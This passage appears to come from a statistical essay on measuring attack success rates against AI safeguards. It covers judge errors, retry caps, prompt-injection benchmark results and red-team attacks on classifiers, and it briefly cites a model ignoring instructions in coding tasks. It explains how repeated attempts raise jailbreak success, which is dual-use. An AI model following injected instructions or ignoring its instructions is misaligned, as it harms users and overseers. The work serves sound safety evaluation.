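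Missed harm has a smaller effect at large N if the misses are independent. A judge that misses 20% of harmful completions multiplies θ by 0.8, so it takes 25% more attempts to reach the same ASR. In a zero-failure test, however, misses weaken the bound by raising it from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − v)), where v is the miss rate. With the 16.4% miss rate that the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark recorded for its evaluators, the bound would be 3.6/n. If the judge misses an entire kind of harm, a test with zero failures provides no evidence about that kind.

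The choice of judge can change the measured success rate. For the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues reported an ASR@1,000 of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. The first judge may have raised false alarms or the second may have missed real successes, and the two totals alone don't show which.

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 completions for each of 313 harmful requests and used an automatic judge to flag harmful ones. The judge flagged at least one completion for 74.0% of the requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 17.9% with another open model, Olmo-3-7B. A false-alarm rate of one in 50,000 completions would be enough to produce the whole Olmo figure. If the rate was the same for both models, it couldn't have been much higher than that, so most of the Llama figure must come from real harmful completions. But the rate may differ between models, since some write refusals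 that are easier to mistake for harmful answers.

A second check of the completions that the judge flags can catch its false alarms. If 159 requests with 1,000 attempts each produced only harmless completions, a judge with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 159 of the 159,000 completions, few enough for a person to read. The person should keep reading a request's flagged completions until one proves harmful, because a false alarm may come before a real success.

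A second automatic judge is cheaper but may make the same mistakes as the first. If both have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, counting only the responses that both flag reduces the false ASR@1,000 from 63% to 0.1%. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the false ASR@1,000 would be nearly 10%.

### Random sampling and adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, people or programs search for prompts that make the system fail, instead of drawing prompts at random. This can find failures that a random sample of any practical size would miss. For example, a short search by Redwood Research's team found that the story classifier missed injuries more obvious than any it had missed in the random test.

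The share of an adversarial tester's attempts that succeed doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because the tester deliberately chooses unusual prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss failures that users will encounter, if it covers the wrong prompts or stops too soon. A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't give a 3/n bound, however many prompts the tester tried.

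Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine a search with a probability estimate. They generate prompts from a fixed random process, keep the worst tenth or so, explore similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. If each step keeps a tenth of the probability, prompts that survive three steps belong to the worst 0.1%. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts are artificial strings of word pieces, and changing the process that generates them changes the probabilities. They present their figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, and say the figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

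A developer can better estimate the real failure rate by using adversarial testing to find a dangerous kind of prompt and then checking how common that kind is in past traffic. If it makes up one prompt in 100,000 and the pipeline fails on 30% of such prompts, it adds about three failures per million prompts. If a random sample of 300,000 past prompts contains none of that kind, its share was probably below one in 100,000, so it caused at most about ten failures per million prompts, even if the pipeline failed on all of them. This bound holds only while users behave as before. Once someone publishes a prompt that causes failures, its share of traffic can rise sharply.

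## Which figures describe the risk of the whole pipeline?

A bound on failures per million prompts helps a developer whose users mostly ask ordinary questions. The developer may also need other figures to find out what a determined user could get out of the service, or how many innocent people it turns away.

| Figure | Question it answers | Unit | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate, m | How often does the classifier accept a harmful completion? | Share of harmful completions | How often the model produces harm, and what the system does after a rejection |
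| Harmful share of accepted draws | With one draw per prompt, how much of what passes is harmful? | Share of accepted completions | Prompts whose completions the classifier usually rejects |
| Served failure rate | How often does a prompt end in a harmful completion? | Share of prompts | Users who ask again |
| ASR@N, as a curve | How many harmful requests succeed within N attempts? | Share of requests, at each N | How common such requests are in real traffic |
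| Attempts needed for a given success rate | How much effort does an attack take? | Attempts | Requests that never succeed |
| Success in every one of N attempts | Does a request work reliably? | Share of requests | Requests that work only now and then |
| Worst-query risk | How dangerous is the riskiest of n prompts? | Probability | How many other prompts are nearly as dangerous |
| Expected harmful outputs per day | How much harm leaves the system? | Completions per day | How serious each one is |
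| Severity-weighted harm | How much damage do the failures do? | Points on a chosen scale | The judgement behind the weights |
| Harmless requests refused | What do innocent users lose? | Share of harmless requests | Whether the same people lose out each time |

The figures have different denominators, so converting one into another requires knowing how p varies across prompts and how many draws or attempts the system allows.

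### One million prompts a day

Suppose a service receives one million prompts a day from the two-group population, in which 1% of prompts are dangerous. The service uses the example classifier, with m = 1% and a = 5%.

| Retry cap K | Harmful completions served per day | Ordinary prompts refused per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 50,431 |
| 2 | 207 | 2,569 |
| 3 | 302 | 131 |
| No cap | 5,114 | 0 |

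The classifier misses 1% of harmful completions in every row, but the number of harmful completions depends on how often the pipeline redraws. With one draw per prompt, the model produces about 10,900 harmful completions a day and the classifier misses 109. With unlimited redraws, each dangerous prompt takes an average of about 52 draws, so the model produces about 511,000 harmful completions a day and the classifier misses about 5,100.

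The harmful share of accepted draws, 0.012%, describes the single-draw service well, because its users see exactly the accepted completions. With unlimited redraws, this figure is too low by the same factor of 44 as before.

Neither daily total accounts for users who retry. If the 10,000 dangerous prompts came from 10,000 people and each tried 100 times, about 6,300 people would succeed against the single-draw service. A user needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success against that service, but only five against the one with unlimited redraws.

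### Matching the figure to the threat

For ordinary users, the served failure rate should be reported with the share of harmless requests refused, because a developer can improve either one by making the other worse. The single-draw service fails on 0.011% of prompts and refuses 5.1% of harmless ones. With a cap of two draws, the figures are 0.021% and 0.26%. The expected number of harmful outputs per day also accounts for the scale of the service, so it is useful to whoever handles the complaints.

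To describe the risk from one persistent user, the developer needs ASR@N plotted as a curve over N. Account limits determine how large an N that user can reach.

If a single harmful completion could lead to a disaster, the developer cares about the chance of at least one across all users. Keeping that chance below 1% a year at a million prompts a day would require a failure rate below about one in 36 billion prompts, whereas the single-draw service produces 109 harmful completions a day. Confirming such a low rate by random testing would take more than 100 billion prompts without a failure. For such harms, the developer has to rely on estimates of worst-query risk and on deliberate searches for failures, and may decide that the model shouldn't have the dangerous ability at all.

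Other harms require an attacker to succeed many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety testing of the company's flagship model, gives this as a reason to worry less about any single response that gets past one layer of the model's biological safeguards. OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help across several steps.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the attacker can retry each step. If a project needs S separate answers, and each attempt at each answer succeeds independently with probability θ, the chance of getting all of them within N attempts apiece is

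(1 − (1 − θ)^N)^S

If a project has ten steps and each attempt at a step has a θ = 50% chance of success, a user who gets one attempt per step completes the project 0.1% of the time. With seven attempts per step, the chance is 92%. So the need for many good answers protects well only if something also limits the attempts, or if the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one and doesn't know which steps to retry.

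Another measure is whether an attack succeeds in all N attempts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose it as a test of reliability, and argue that a prompt that works every time is more dangerous than one that worked once by luck. It is a reasonable way to compare attacks, but it can greatly understate risk. A request with θ = 50% has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in all ten of ten attempts, although its user would usually have a harmful completion after one or two.

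Experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues also show how easily the judge can affect such a measure. In one set, they repeated the judge's verdict but not the attack, and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". Raising the required number of verdicts from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. When they turned off the randomness in the judge, the drop disappeared. For one attack, the success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 86% with a deterministic judge and 32% with a highly random one. A reader who saw only those two percentages would probably attribute the difference to the language model rather than the judge. The experiments used small models and a small set of requests, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere.

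Failures should be counted separately by severity when minor ones greatly outnumber serious ones. OpenAI replayed 50,319 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, and graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour, such as ignoring instructions. Flags at the two lowest severity levels appeared on 14.8% of tasks, and flags at level 3 or above on 0.083%. A combined rate of about 15% would barely change if the serious failures doubled. If a level 3 flag counted for 1,000 points and a lower-level flag for one, serious failures would dominate the total. Because the total depends so heavily on the weights, a developer who publishes a weighted total should also publish the count at each level.

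### Views, demands and hours

YouTube has had to choose between similar figures, and it publishes a *violative view rate*, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Reviewers check a sample of views, so each video counts in proportion to how often it is watched. The closest equivalent for a language model is the harmful share of the completions that users see, which in the example is 0.012% with one draw and 0.51% with unlimited redraws.

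A view rate measures exposure, so it suits harms to the viewer, as when a child comes across a violent clip, but it suits harms to third parties less well. If someone extracts dangerous instructions on the hundredth attempt, that adds one harmful view to a total of millions, so the rate barely changes.

The international standard IEC 61508 sets failure targets for safety equipment according to how often a safety function is needed. A function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown valve, gets a target for its average probability of failure per demand. A function that works often or continuously gets a target for dangerous failures per hour. The valve might be needed once in several years, so it makes sense to limit the probability that it fails on that occasion. A busy filter has a demand every fraction of a second, so it is closer to the second kind of function.

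The single-draw service fails on about 109 prompts per million, or 4.5 times an hour at a million prompts a day. If traffic grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the service fails 45 times an hour, but its failure rate per prompt stays the same. With unlimited redraws, it would fail 213 times an hour at the original traffic. A per-prompt figure allows a fair comparison between small and large services, while a per-hour figure shows how much harm each causes.

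### Published success rates by number of attempts

Developers publish attempt curves mostly for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. An attempt succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions. The statistics are otherwise the same as for ASR@N, with a test scenario in place of a request.

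Several of the published figures come from benchmarks run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a passage from Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5 that compares the model with Opus 4.8 and several rivals. VentureBeat covered Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, those of Opus 4.8.

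| Model and test | Extra safeguards | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | Unclear | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | On | – | 57.1% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, coding | Off | 0% | 0% in 200 | VentureBeat |
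| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | Off | 7.03% | – | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | On | 2.09% | – | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | Unclear | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Unclear | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | On | – | 8.5% in 15 | OpenAI |

The rows with safeguards off measure a component, the language model. Those with safeguards on measure something much closer to the whole system.

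The 4.7% single-attempt success rate for Opus 4.5 is not enough to predict the results of repeated attempts. If every scenario had that rate, 38% would succeed within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, which implies that success rates differ widely between scenarios. More than a third of scenarios had no success in 100 attempts. If the share without a success kept shrinking by the same factor for each tenfold increase in attempts, about 79% of scenarios would succeed within 1,000. This is a rough estimate because it extrapolates from only two points.

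For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts by about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages equal 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, attempts succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards, and a 95% interval for the 57.1% would run from about 29% to 82%. The same model's coding result was 0%, so an average of the two settings would not describe the risk in either.

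In the coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them, so the safeguards as a whole let through roughly 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is far above the 1% miss rate in the worked examples, although here an adaptive attacker chose the inputs. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the same model's single-attempt rate was 0.5%, a fourteenth of its unprotected rate in the coding test. Because the model was the same, much of this difference must come from the attacks and the tasks, along with any difference in safeguards.

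Benchmarks with the same name can also give different results. In the passage about Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fails within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases. OpenAI reports 27.0% for the same model, on a set of 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its contests. The two companies may have used different attacks, scenarios or settings, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable. Comparing each model with GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test is somewhat safer. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was just under a third, which still favours Opus 5 if such ratios carry over from one version of the test to another.

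The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios users will face, the share of vulnerable scenarios would be below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. Test designers don't sample scenarios at random, so even this bound is optimistic for real use.

### A hundred attempts without ASR@100

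A test can allow many attempts and still report a rate per attempt. Anthropic describes an internal test of its browser agent in which an adaptive attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment, but the success rate is a percentage of all attacks. A reader could easily mistake this rate for ASR@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

Suppose 100 environments are each attacked 100 times, and exactly one attack succeeds in each. Anthropic's measure, the percentage of attacks that succeed, is 1%, but ASR@100 is 100% because every environment has failed at least once. If instead all 100 attacks succeed in one environment and none succeed elsewhere, both measures are 1%. Like the pooled false-negative rate, Anthropic's measure doesn't show how the failures are spread.

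OpenAI uses the same kind of unit for its own automated injection test. It reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success in every scenario, about 3% of scenarios would fail within 15 attempts and 88% within 1,000. The true figure at 1,000 is probably lower because scenarios differ, but the average rate is not enough to estimate how much lower.

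For attacks over several turns of conversation, OpenAI does use a cumulative measure, which it calls worst-case defender success. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, so the measure equals 1 − ASR@n. OpenAI ran this test without the model's production safeguards, so the resulting curve describes the risk from a persistent attacker for one component rather than for the whole pipeline.

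### Classifiers and red teams

Anthropic has published component and system figures for the classifiers that guard its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The component tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* use about 7,000 stored exchanges from *red-teamers*, people paid to try to get past the safeguards. The classifiers hadn't trained on any exchanges from these people. An attack succeeds if the response is harmful and the classifier never flags it, so the success rate is the nearest published figure to m.

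Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against one classifier, a small probe that reads the language model's internal activity, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Combining the probe with a separate classifier did better. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring may underestimate the true success rate. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the test measures how the classifier handles existing attacks, not how quickly someone could find a new one.

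To measure that, Anthropic had red-teamers attack complete systems, with the classifiers on, to try to get detailed answers to eight target questions. A *high-risk vulnerability* was an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, each meeting at least half as many scoring criteria as an unguarded model's answer. The table adds 95% intervals, which assume the discoveries were independent random events.

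| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Discoveries per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0.050% |

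These figures describe the whole system and cover both sides of the trade-off, since they include the share of real traffic refused. The paper ranks the final system as the most robust by discovery rate. But the intervals overlap heavily, and a system with the same discovery rate as the previous generation would have produced at most one discovery in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, so the effort per attempt may have differed.

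The figure of one in 198,000 is a rate of discovery, not the chance that an attack gets through, because a person who has found a working attack may be able to use it many times. The time needed for a discovery is easier to interpret. The one vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to find, out of roughly 1,736 hours of attempts, and it didn't yield detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight answers from the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. These results depend on who is attacking and for how long, so those details belong in the report along with the count.

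### Model alone or model with safeguards

OpenAI's card for Astra also contains both kinds of figure. With the production safeguards off, the model refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of a stored set of adversarial prompts, depending on the topic. The rate was lowest for cybersecurity (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of the cybersecurity prompts and 5.8% of one of the biological sets.

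OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison makes the older model look worse than it would in ordinary use because the attackers who wrote the prompts were trying to defeat earlier OpenAI models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one attacker, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each set from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data.

With safeguards on, the results are less impressive but closer to what a user would encounter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguarded configuration failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.8%. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A developer who saw only the first pair of figures would not know that researchers with legitimate questions are also refused more often.

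The 17.1% is not a rate of serious harm, because responses that aren't refusals vary greatly in risk, as SecureBio noted in its assessment of the earlier model. The 17.1% is also higher than the model-only failure rates on OpenAI's stored biological prompts, which were under 3%, even though adding safeguards can only block more responses. The two organisations asked different questions and set different thresholds for refusal, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure what the safeguards contribute.

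Four private companies also attacked Astra with its safeguards on, and had more information about what the system was blocking than an ordinary user would. None found an attack that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new attacks that obtained help with exploiting software, and the company says it has added mitigations. One measured part of those searches used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a type of AI chip. Computing time is a sensible measure of effort, but dividing failures by it doesn't give a failure rate per attempt, because the number of attempts per hour depends on how efficient the attacker is.

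A relative improvement is even harder to interpret without a baseline. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that the cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. If the category of harmful activity had stayed the same, the earlier safeguards could have blocked at most about 10% of it, because the new ones can't block more than 100%. OpenAI more likely widened what it blocks, since it also describes taking a more conservative approach. In that case, some of the increase may be harmless requests.

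### A minimum report

Six items would let a reader work out which of these figures apply to a system, and redo the calculations for a different use.

- **Pipeline type.** The developer should state whether the system refuses, redraws, switches models or picks the best of several completions after a rejection, and which safeguards were on during the test. The share of harmless requests refused in the same configuration belongs here too.
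- **Retry cap.** For the invented service, moving K from one to unlimited changes the daily number of harmful completions from 109 to 5,114. Any limit on flags per account should accompany it, at least as an approximate range if the exact number has to stay secret.
- **Number of attempts.** Success rates should cover several values of N, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with a clear statement of whether the denominator is attempts or requests.
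- **Spread over prompts.** A histogram of success rates by request is best. If that reveals too much, the developer can give the share of requests with no successes and the share that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The source of the requests matters as well. Feng and colleagues caution that the distribution they fit belongs to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge, and may change with any of them.
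- **Judge.** The report should name the person or model that decided what was harmful, with its measured error rates and any randomness in its verdicts.
- **Intervals.** They should reflect the number of independent prompts or requests. If 63% of 159 requests succeed within 100 attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 71%, even though the test involved 15,900 attempts.

The served failure rate needs an interval too. If the developer of the single-draw service tested 100,000 random prompts and found 11 failures, the estimate would be 110 per million, with a 95% interval from about 55 to 197. At a million prompts a day, the service would probably let through between 55 and 197 harmful completions a day, as long as the traffic stays the same and the judge is right.
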